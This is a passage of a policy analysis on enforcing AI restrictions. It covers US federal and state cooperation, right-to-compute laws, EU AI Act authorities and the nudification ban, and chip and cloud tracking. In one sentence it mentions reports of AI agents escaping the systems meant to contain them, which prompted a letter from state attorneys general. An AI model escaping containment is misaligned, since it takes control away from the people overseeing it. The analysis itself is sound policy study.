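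Between these extremes, federal staff handling 2,000 cases a year could match the old rate of 20 per cent alone, as long as there were no more than 10,000 regulated parties. There might be fewer than 10,000 websites that host users' images, but those sites certainly have more users than that. The 10,000 limit depends on the invented workload, and a case involving a frontier developer would take far more effort than one involving a single user. Still, officials could do this calculation for any proposed rule before Congress votes on it.

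### From most to least exposed

A ranking by exposure to noncooperation follows mainly from the number of regulated parties and from whether they have any reason to come forward.

1. A ban on holding or running open-weight models is the most exposed. It may cover millions of people, most of them leave no trace, and neither a victim nor a licence application would bring them to an official's attention. A state could create a local gap in enforcement simply by having no offence of its own.

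2. Bans on particular uses come next, because individual offenders are also numerous. Victims report some of them, though, and a rule on platforms gives the federal government a smaller group to regulate. The position of any one ban depends on what it forbids. A ban on sexual images of real people is much less exposed than a ban on a use that is popular in the state, which could be almost as hard to enforce as a ban on possession.

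3. A ban on superintelligence is only slightly exposed while very few companies can attempt to build one. It would become more so as costs fell or if the definition covered models that people already run. Unlike a licence, it gives developers no reason to identify themselves, so the agency would value state tips and records more.

4. Approval before release hardly depends on the states. Developers that want to sell their models have to apply, and the public would soon notice one that had not. A company that never released its model could escape notice, but local police would be unlikely to find it.

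5. Government evaluators inside companies are the least exposed, since the same federal team would detect a violation, gather the evidence and advise the Commerce Secretary on whether to stop the model. A hostile state could refuse to lend university staff and could make the evaluators' work less comfortable, but it would have no other help to withdraw.

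## Whether states would refuse, and the case for letting them

A federal ban on keeping certain AI models would need state police to enforce it, but that matters only if states refuse to provide them. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that states want more regulation of AI than the federal government does. One state legislature has passed a law against restricting computing, and several have considered one. Many more have regulated AI themselves, and the attorneys general of nearly half the states have asked Congress to regulate it too.

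### The right to compute

Montana enacted the first right-to-compute law in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts people's private use of computing for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Judges apply a similar test to laws that restrict political speech, and few of those laws survive it. The Act covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. It lists some compelling interests, including stopping fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances caused by data centres.

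In the preamble, legislators complained about restrictions proposed by "federal and state governments", but the operative text applies only to state and local government, and nothing in it "may be construed to preempt federal laws". The right also covers only lawful purposes, and running a model that Congress had banned would arguably not be lawful. In *Coats v. Dish Network* (2015), Colorado's highest court held that a state law protecting "lawful" activities outside work did not protect an employee fired for using medical cannabis at home, because the drug was still illegal under federal law.

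Unlike Missouri's gun law, the Montana Act does not forbid state officers from helping federal agents, so a police chief could join a federal search for banned models. The owner of a seized computer might sue, arguing that the chief's help was itself a government action restricting computing. The suit would probably fail because the Act protects only "lawful" uses, but a cautious chief might stay out of the search to avoid being sued.

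So far the Act has mainly restrained Montana's own local governments. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any such project (Vanderby 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). County commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate it at all. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said their chair, Mark Morse. In November 2026 the company CubCloud AI sued the city of Missoula, arguing that its ban on data centres violated the Act (Fairbanks 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*).

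New Hampshire came closest to following Montana. The New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026) also included a clause that it should not be read "to preempt applicable federal law". According to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), the House passed the bill in March, but the Senate sent it to interim study in May. Interim study usually ends a bill's chances for the session. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of technology, listed bills in Ohio and South Carolina that spring as introduced but not enacted. The technology site Gizmodo reported that Idaho's bill failed in committee.

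The movement's arguments go further than its statutes. Barkley and Chinault say it would be an infringement to tell a family that its home AI system was too powerful to run without special approval, and they object to licences tied to computing thresholds. They were writing about state proposals, but their objections would also apply to a federal training licence or a ban on open-weight models. For now, the movement sides with the White House. In its letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), ALEC Action, the lobbying arm of a group that drafts model bills for state legislators, called the idea "squarely in line with" President Trump's AI plans. The movement would become a form of resistance if a later administration restricted AI.

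### Tax breaks, sandboxes and data centres

States have also competed for AI companies. About three dozen states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Utah and Texas run *regulatory sandboxes*, which let companies test products under relaxed rules while officials watch. A sandbox can relax only the state's own rules, so participating companies would still have to obey a federal restriction. Rubenstein notes that states have set up their sandboxes without coordinating them, and suggests that Congress create a national programme so that states can learn from each other's results.

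The competition has weakened as voters in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states have turned against data centres. An Ohio bill would halve the sales tax break for future sites, limit their water use and make them pay for their own grid connections (GovTech, *Ohio Lawmakers Set to Vote on State's First Data Center Rules*, 2026). Oklahoma's Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, signed two laws to protect groundwater and keep data centres' costs off other customers' electricity bills (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections*, 2026). In September California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed earlier attempts, signed seven bills meant to make the industry cover its own costs (LAist, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers as voters turn against the industry*, 2026). But ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) includes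 a model law against taxes that single out AI or data centres.

State laws restricting data centres are weak evidence of whether a state would help enforce a safety rule, because someone who objects to a data centre's water use may not care what companies train inside it. But a state that no longer wants data centres gains less by sheltering the companies that use them, which weakens one reason for refusing.

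### States that want more regulation

ALEC Action counted more than 2,000 state bills on AI and related technologies, and more than 100 state laws enacted in 2025. States introduced even more bills in 2026, including some from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report. California and New York passed laws in 2025 requiring developers of the largest models to write plans for preventing catastrophes such as a biological attack. In 2026 the Illinois legislature almost unanimously approved a similar bill that would also require an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their plans. Asked about Trump's opposition, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

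On 24 September 2026 a group of attorneys general asked congressional leaders for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols". Their letter, which followed reports of AI agents escaping the systems meant to contain them, called for federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to pace the technology's advance. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gives the number of states as 23, though its list, with New York, comes to 24. The District of Columbia and American Samoa also signed.

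Those 24 states contain a little over half of the US population, and most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in one of them, California. But Oklahoma's was the only Republican attorney general to sign. Texas and Tennessee, where companies have built some of the largest AI data centres, did not join. The signatories also asked for federal staff to test frontier models, which does not commit local police to looking for copies of banned ones. A state legislature or city council would usually have to pay for that search.

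### Washington against state AI laws

The actual conflict over AI is about states that regulate more than the president would like. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order could not cancel any of them, because a president generally cannot preempt state law alone. Trump instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue the states, the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from the states on the list.

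The order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's. Passed in 2024, the law was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems in important decisions, and it required companies using such systems to assess their effects. The order told the Federal Trade Commission to explain why such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The theory is that a law forces a company to deceive customers if it makes the company alter a model's accurate answers. A leaked draft of the order had also attacked California's frontier law, but the final version left it out. Colorado's legislators had doubts of their own and had already postponed their law from February to June 2026. By then, ABC News reported, lawmakers in other states had also stepped back from broad attempts to hold developers accountable for bias and were writing narrower bills.

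The order's most specific threat was to withhold broadband money. Congress set aside $42.45 billion in 2021 to extend high-speed internet, and more than $21 billion of it may not be needed for building networks. The order told the Commerce Department to withhold that leftover money, as far as the law allowed, from states with listed AI laws. Bullock thinks the funding threats could influence states more than anything else in the order, but he also quotes an argument that smaller conservative states with many rural residents need the money, while California and New York can do without it. The threat is therefore weakest against the states with the strictest laws. It also has the same legal weakness as other grant conditions that Congress did not write.

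The task force, which the Justice Department announced in January 2026, has a different legal problem. Judges have long inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the *dormant commerce clause*. In 1970 the Supreme Court used it to strike down an Arizona order that would have required a company to pack its cantaloupes in the state. But state AI laws mostly treat local and outside companies alike, and in 2023 the Court refused to strike down California's rules on how pigs are housed, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

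The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds a technical reason for doubt. In 1997 a federal judge blocked a New York law on sexual material online, partly because websites could not tell where their readers were. Companies can now locate their users and adjust a product for each state, so differences between state laws burden them less.

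By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the order, ABC News reported. A private company, Musk's xAI, got a ruling first. It sued Minnesota on free speech grounds over a ban on technology that makes realistic nude images of people, five days before the ban was due to take effect on 1 August with penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He added that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech, and xAI has appealed.

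### Stopping a legislature is easier

Suppose Congress gave AI companies a right to operate free of certain state rules, which Trump could not do alone. Enforcing that law would take almost no staff, because a state that broke it would have published the violation in its own statutes. A judge could issue an injunction ordering the official who enforces the state law to stop. xAI's suit named one person, Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. Courts would seldom need to punish anyone, because state officials nearly always obey a final court order.

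Companies would also bring most of the lawsuits against state AI laws themselves. The social network X and other private plaintiffs sued over a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the law because a 1996 federal statute protects websites from liability for what their users post. Bullock expects companies to challenge any state AI law that is expensive to follow and plausibly conflicts with federal rules, since they could sue without help from the Justice Department.

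A federal ban on keeping a model works differently, because an injunction against Montana would not remove a file from anyone's computer in Billings. A government that wants less regulation also loses nothing when states decline to act. Even if the courts blocked every state law on Trump's list, Washington would still lack the staff to enforce its own ban.

States can make injunctions harder to get by leaving enforcement to private people. A 2021 Texas law let them sue anyone who helped with a forbidden abortion, and the Supreme Court held in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021) that clinics could not sue the state's attorney general, judges or court clerks to block the law in advance. If a state let its residents sue AI companies in the same way, the companies might have to raise federal law as a defence in one lawsuit after another.

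### Why resistance might be useful

The law professors Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken gave the idea its name in *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009). Scholars had usually described states either as independent rivals of the federal government or as its helpers. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken pointed out that a helper can also be an effective critic, because federal officials depend on its staff and knowledge. Their examples included states that used federally approved welfare experiments to try to change the national debate, and states and cities that refused to take part in some searches and surveillance under the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001. They were wary of the anti-commandeering rule, because a state that stays out of a federal programme has less influence over it than one that takes part and objects.

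Rubenstein applies the argument to AI, and thinks that when technology changes quickly, "too little friction can be as dangerous as too much". If a state finds that federal standards for AI sandboxes do not work in practice, its difficulties could lead Washington to revise them. When a state and a president disagree about how to carry out a law, they have to return to what Congress wrote. A state can also keep a former president's policy in its own law, so that policy changes less sharply between administrations.

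He also defends laws whose effects spill into other states. If Colorado makes companies assess their AI systems, customers elsewhere may benefit too. A patchwork of state laws also gives the industry a reason to compromise in Congress. He admits that the patchwork has drawbacks, and cites an insurer that gave up an AI tool for assessing applicants because it could not easily satisfy three states' conflicting rules.

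Cannabis offers some support for letting states refuse, because the federal government eventually adopted much of the states' licensing system. But a police department that merely stops looking for a banned AI model creates no system for the federal government to copy and little evidence about whether the ban was wise.

### One lenient state

Colorado's spillover could help people in Kansas because it made companies more careful, but a lenient state's spillover could harm them. If a developer in one state released a model that helped criminals attack computer networks, the victims could be in any state, and strict enforcement by the other 49 would not protect them. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem, because everyone's protection depends on whoever provides the least.

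An invented example shows why a state might still be lenient. Suppose a state earns $1 billion a year in taxes and wages from developers that it shelters from a federal limit, and their extra freedom adds a 5 per cent chance each year of an accident costing the country $100 billion. The expected national loss is $5 billion a year. If the state has 3 per cent of the population and bears the same share of the harm, its own expected loss is $150 million, so it gains $850 million by refusing to help enforce the limit. The rest of the country has an expected loss of $4.85 billion. California, with about 12 per cent of the population, would still gain, because its expected loss would be $600 million. Refusing would lose a state money only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm, and no state has a fifth of the population.

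Defenders of resistance can answer that a state's refusal does not suspend the federal rule. The federal government could still act against a large developer, so a lenient state would mainly shelter people running open-weight models at home, though the risk there may also be serious. Defenders can also argue that a uniform rule can be wrong everywhere at once, and that dissenting states might reveal the mistake. This is a good argument for rules on hiring software or medical tools, where officials can correct an error after seeing its effects. It is much weaker when a single failure could be catastrophic, because the country might learn that the lenient state was wrong only when it was too late to correct the error.

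### When states would refuse

In the invented example, the state refuses because the gains are local and most of the harm falls elsewhere. Both conditions can apply even when there is no dispute over AI. Maine, for example, would have paid for REAL ID licences whose security benefits went mostly to the country as a whole. Nevada set a token speeding fine for a similar reason, since the federal limit saved fuel nationally while local drivers lost time.

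States are more likely to refuse, and to keep refusing, when an issue divides the parties. Sanctuary policies are the clearest case, since the states that restrict help to immigration officers are mostly governed by Democrats. Attitudes to AI are not yet so firmly divided by party. Illinois Republicans voted for the audit bill, and Montana's right-to-compute law had support from both parties. But a Republican state that complained little when Trump's officials held back a model might object if a Democratic president did the same. Bullock expects politicians in conservative states to avoid a conflict with the present administration over AI, and a change of president would remove that reason to cooperate.

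Some of the restrictions that states would most want to resist don't depend on state enforcement. A state hosting large data centres would have much to gain from resisting a limit on frontier training, but federal officers could enforce that limit without the state's help. A ban on sexual images of real people depends more on local police, but states would probably keep helping, because the victims live and vote in those states and few voters would defend the offenders.

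State responses to a ban on open-weight models would be harder to predict. No single company would gain much from a state's refusal, because the models are free, but many hobbyists, researchers and small businesses would lose something they already use. Some would probably see a search for their software the way gun owners see a search for their guns. A few states might pass laws against helping to enforce the ban, as Missouri did with federal gun laws. Elsewhere, police would more likely give the ban a low priority, because they would have to pay for the searches while most of the benefit went to people in other places. That would need no vote and might leave no public record, and federal officials might notice it only when few cases arrived.

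## The European Union: a duty to enforce that is not always met

Member countries of the European Union must enforce its laws and, unlike American states, can be taken to court and fined if they decline. The European Commission, the Union's executive, relies on this duty because it has no police force and few inspectors. The first two years of the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, suggest that the duty is not enough to secure enforcement, and that the anti-commandeering rule therefore explains only part of the trouble with American federal bans.

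### Taking a country to court

When a government misses an EU deadline, the Commission first sends a letter of formal notice, which sets out the suspected breach. The government normally has two months to answer. If the Commission is not satisfied with the answer, it sends a reasoned opinion, a formal demand to comply that usually allows another two months. After that, the Commission can sue the country in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which usually takes 18 months to two years to rule. The Commission can let months pass between these steps. Most cases end before they reach the Court because the government complies.

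The Commission sends the first letters routinely. In September 2026 it sent them to nearly every member country for missing deadlines on energy, pollution and human trafficking laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Eighteen countries got one over electricity market rules alone.

Those laws were *directives*, which each country has to turn into national law. If a government does not report having done so, the Commission can ask for a fine the first time it goes to court. The AI Act is a *regulation*, which applies directly in every country, and in a first case over a regulation the court only declares the breach. The Commission has to sue and win a second time before the country pays anything.

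A determined government can therefore delay compliance for years. The Commission sent Hungary its first letter about the treatment of asylum seekers in December 2015 and sued three years later. Hungary lost in December 2020 but did not fully comply, so the Commission went back to court. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from the country's EU funds. The Court can act sooner through interim orders. In October 2021, about eighteen months after the Commission's first letter to Poland about the disciplining of judges, the Court ordered the country to pay €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order on the matter.

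### Who supervises what under the AI Act

National governments do most of the enforcement under the AI Act. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament, that each must name at least one *notifying authority*, which approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Each must also name a *market surveillance authority*, which checks systems already on the market. It can demand documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

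The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, which other products can build on. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them in the EU and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission did not need any national government's help to question OpenAI and Anthropic, and by late November it had asked them how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

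The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, moved more supervision to the AI Office. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the office now also supervises AI systems built on a model made by the same provider or a company in its group, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

| AI product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
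| A chatbot from the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| An AI tool built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A hiring tool that a small firm built on another company's model | National authority |
| AI that EU institutions use themselves | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Complaints about systems the AI Office doesn't oversee go to national authorities. The office may pass on any that reach it by mistake, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, but that helps only if the country concerned has an authority to receive them.

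### The missing authorities

Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Marcelin reports that in March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Three of those eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, had not formally adopted their decisions when the Commission updated the list that spring. France, Germany and Poland were among the nineteen countries with no contact point listed.

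The tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu counted differently in mid-June 2026, finding that nine countries had named both kinds of authority, twelve had named one or had plans under way, and six had named none. Denmark is an example of why the counts disagree. That month a Luxembourg official listed it among the few countries whose national law let them enforce the Act's bans, but in August the newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that Denmark had not yet appointed a supervisor. Both could be right, since a law covering the bans might not cover the transparency rules that had just taken effect.

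An authority on the list may still be unable to act. "Until national laws are voted, we are not competent," Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares (2026) in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*. Her office could use data protection law in cases involving personal data, but it had no powers under the AI Act.

Several governments have since caught up. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late, and made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, the main supervisor, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Ireland set up its AI office at about the same time. Austria, however, still had no competent authority on 2 December, according to a Green party press release, APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne*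 (2026).

The Act also requires governments to give their authorities adequate staff and money, but it sets no number. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reported that the German agency got more than 40 new posts for its AI work. If every member country hired at the same rate per person, the Union would gain about 215 officials, fewer than half the number of US federal truck inspectors. The AI Office is not well staffed either, though it has only a few companies to watch. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and its safety unit had about 40 in October, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

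### Postponed duties

The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's most demanding duties for national authorities to enforce, which cover *high-risk* systems such as AI that screens job applicants or decides on credit. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The change appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the first of the old deadlines, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

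Legislators wanted technical standards and other support for companies to be ready first, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Companies can use these standards to show that they meet the law's general requirements, but the European standards bodies were well behind schedule. Without the standards, a national inspector would also have found it harder to judge a hiring tool.

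Like the REAL ID postponements, this one relieved companies and also governments that were not ready. Few national authorities could have enforced the high-risk duties in August 2026, so keeping that date would have exposed many gaps in enforcement. But the EU legislature set a new date by law, whereas American officials moved theirs eight times. If the Union postpones the duties again in 2027, governments and companies will have much the same reason to wait as American states and travellers had.

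### The first days of the nudification ban

The first real test of the national authorities came on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act's ban took effect on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Köver explains that general image generators may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

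National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, and victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Omnibus determines which regulator handles a case. The AI Office would handle Grok, the chatbot on the social network X that people used to make nudified images early in the year, because one corporate group controls the model, the chatbot and the platform. National authorities would handle an obscure website that runs on someone else's model.

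Most of the dedicated sites appear to be of the second kind. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the first morning of the ban. The sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The testers uploaded an AI-generated photograph to ten sites, to avoid using one of a real person. None rejected it for its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. At least two of the sites said they sent photographs to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

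Calling this a failure of enforcement after a few hours would be unfair, because an authority has to investigate before it can order a site off the market, and the test could not establish how a site would treat a photograph of a real person. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027. Still, Germany and Italy were among the better-prepared countries, since both had laws giving an authority power to act. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that seemed to have closed was one under Estonian law, which suggests that operators outside the Union felt less pressure to comply. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green in the European Parliament, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

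Under the AI Act, an authority that restricts a banned system must tell the Commission and the other EU countries. If none of them objects within 30 days, all the other countries must restrict it too. One active regulator could therefore investigate for the whole Union, but each country would still need its own authority to enforce the restriction, and Austria did not have one.

On the first day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their stores, search results and other services. That route reaches the public through a few large companies and does not depend on national authorities.

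### Ireland and the data protection rules

The Union has a longer record with its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. When a company operates across borders, the regulator in the country of its main European base leads the case. Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have that base in Ireland, so privacy complaints from across the Union went largely to one small country's Data Protection Commission.

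Ireland's data protection regulator moved slowly. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, counted 164 major cross-border cases that Ireland was responsible for and found 98 per cent unresolved. The regulator disputed the count. On the day the GDPR took effect, an Austrian privacy group complained that Meta's Facebook and Instagram gave users no real choice about the use of their data for advertising. The Irish decision came more than four and a half years later, in January 2023, with fines of €390 million. The Irish regulator had accepted Meta's legal argument for using the data, but other countries' regulators overruled it.

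Those regulators, who sit together on a European board, have also raised Irish fines. Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about their data. The board made Ireland reconsider, and in September 2021 Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million.

The Irish regulator grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to more than 200 a decade later, and its output grew too. By mid-2025 it had fined large technology companies about €4 billion, though it had collected little of that because the companies appealed. Lack of capacity was evidently part of the problem, but more staff would not have changed its reading of Meta's duties, which was more lenient than its counterparts'. Ireland also had a reason to be lenient, since a few American companies pay a large share of its corporation tax while most of their European users live elsewhere. The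 regulator is independent of the government, however, and its defenders say that decisions against such wealthy companies had to be thorough enough to survive in court.

In the GDPR's first seven years, the Commission did not sue Ireland over these delays. Ireland had named a regulator, given it powers and raised its budget, so a claim that it was too slow or too soft would have been hard to prove. The Union instead wrote time limits for cross-border cases into a new regulation, which will apply from April 2027 and generally allows 15 months for an investigation.

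The AI Act avoids some of this trouble because a national authority can act against a system on sale in its own country, wherever the provider is based. NewsIreland.EU expects the new Irish AI office to have a leading role in enforcement because Meta and Google are there. The Omnibus has made that less likely by giving the EU's AI Office responsibility for most of the systems those companies build on their own models.

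### Regulators without powers

The Digital Services Act is a closer precedent for the missing AI authorities. It required each country to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024 to supervise online services smaller than those the Commission handles itself. By that July the Commission had opened cases against a dozen countries that had named nobody or given their coordinator too little power, and most of them then complied.

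On 7 May 2025, nearly fifteen months after the deadline, the Commission decided to take the remaining five member states to court. Poland had not named a coordinator. Czechia, Cyprus, Portugal and Spain had each named one but had not given it the powers it needed, and none of the five had set proper penalties. Their residents could complain to an office that could not impose penalties. The Commission could still act against the largest platforms, and it fined X €120 million that December.

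Poland's delay eventually became closer to refusal. Its parliament passed a law to carry out the Act, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026, arguing that it would let officials censor the internet. The veto did not change Poland's duty under EU law to apply the Act.

### Slow, or unwilling

Defenders of the national governments can reply that nearly all the governments were late but almost none refused. Late standards and a shortage of specialists, whom AI companies pay much better, were real obstacles. Germany needed a new statute and wrote one. This reply is convincing for the high-risk duties, which were hard to apply without standards, but not for the missing authorities, because a government needs no technical standard to decide which office will receive complaints. Berdaï said that her colleagues in Luxembourg lacked legal competence "even though we are skilled". Giving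 them that competence required a vote in parliament, and governments decide how soon to ask for one.

While it lasts, low priority has the same effect on enforcement as hostility, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside, as they were with REAL ID. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy. Money, shared experts and a later deadline would help a willing government, but they would have done nothing about Nawrocki's veto, against which the Commission's only recourse is the courts.

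Germany has an AI supervisor with new posts because EU law required one, a result American law could not have produced. A country that has not named a supervisor has to explain why, and most comply before a judge rules. The Court can order a government to name a regulator, fund it and write penalties into law, but it is much harder to order that regulator to be quick or strict.

The procedure is also slow. If the Commission pursued the missing AI authorities at the pace it set under the Digital Services Act, it would have decided to sue in about October 2026. A first judgment would probably come in 2028 and a fine not before 2030. That may be fast enough for an office that will supervise hiring software for decades, but not for one dealing with nudification sites, which can change their names and web addresses in an afternoon.

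## Enforcement at points the national government controls itself

The EU's AI Office could question OpenAI and Anthropic while several member countries still had no working AI regulator, because the office deals with developers directly. Congress could similarly aim a restriction at the few companies that sell advanced chips, rent out large amounts of computing or train the most capable models, all of which federal officials can reach without a state's help. This works only while there are few such companies and federal officials keep using their powers.

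### Chips: sale, export and location

Nvidia designs most of the chips needed for large AI training runs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Federal officials could track each chip at sale, at export and after delivery.

No general federal rule makes sellers report AI chips sold within the United States. Congress could require chip designers and server makers to tell the Commerce Department who bought the chips, how many and where they went. Officials would then investigate any buyer whose total passed a set limit, such as 1,000 chips. An Nvidia H100 does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days at the speed it reaches in practice, so 1,000 of them would do about 3 × 10^24, or 3 per cent of the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order. Someone trying to evade the rule would need more than 30 buyers, each staying within the limit, to collect enough chips for one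 90-day run of that size.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already controls exports. An exporter of restricted chips must apply for a licence, naming the goods, the buyer, the final user and the purpose, and BIS can refuse. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement at once. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) explains that such letters avoid the public notice and comment period that a new rule needs, and that BIS had already used them to stop chip sales to China.

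A licence does not show where a chip goes after delivery. The bipartisan Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set security requirements for exported AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes that chipmakers would also have to report chips that might have gone to forbidden users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to check a chip's location: inspecting the building, accepting the company's word, and having the chip respond to a signal.

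The signal method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip licensed for Singapore could not pass this test from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 45 milliseconds. A disconnected chip gives no answer, so the rule would have to make a missing answer a reason to send an inspector.

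The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them.

A House committee approved the bill by voice vote that month (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By July its supporters expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include it (Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)), and in November it was still a candidate for inclusion (Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026)). The bill covers exports, so it would not help officials find chips in an American warehouse.

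### Cloud companies and their customers

A developer can also rent chips. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly $170 million at $2.50 an hour. A cloud company would notice a customer that size, but it might not know who the customer really was or what the work was for.

To combat money laundering, federal law requires banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a comparable rule for cloud companies. It would have required them to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department. The administration left office without finishing the rule.

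A US restriction would have to cover domestic customers too. It would also need a federal office to combine the reports, because a customer could rent a tenth of the chips it needs from each of ten providers and look ordinary to each of them.

Export law does not clearly cover cloud computing. BIS has treated it as a service outside its rules, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote access by foreign users, Rozenshtein writes. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says this would let BIS license such access and penalise unauthorised use.

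### What a regulator would collect from developers

Developers know things that chip and cloud companies do not, such as what a model can do and whether anyone has stolen its weights. A federal licence would require developers to report planned training runs above the threshold, test results, security failures and major internal uses. Inspectors inside each company could compare its reports with its training logs. A run without a licence, a failed test or a missed report would trigger an investigation or a stop order. The bills before Congress would create parts of this system.

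The government already gets some of the same information through voluntary disclosure. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and quick notice of serious ways to bypass the safeguards. It made these promises after the government had taken two of its models off the market.

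### The export controls of June 2026

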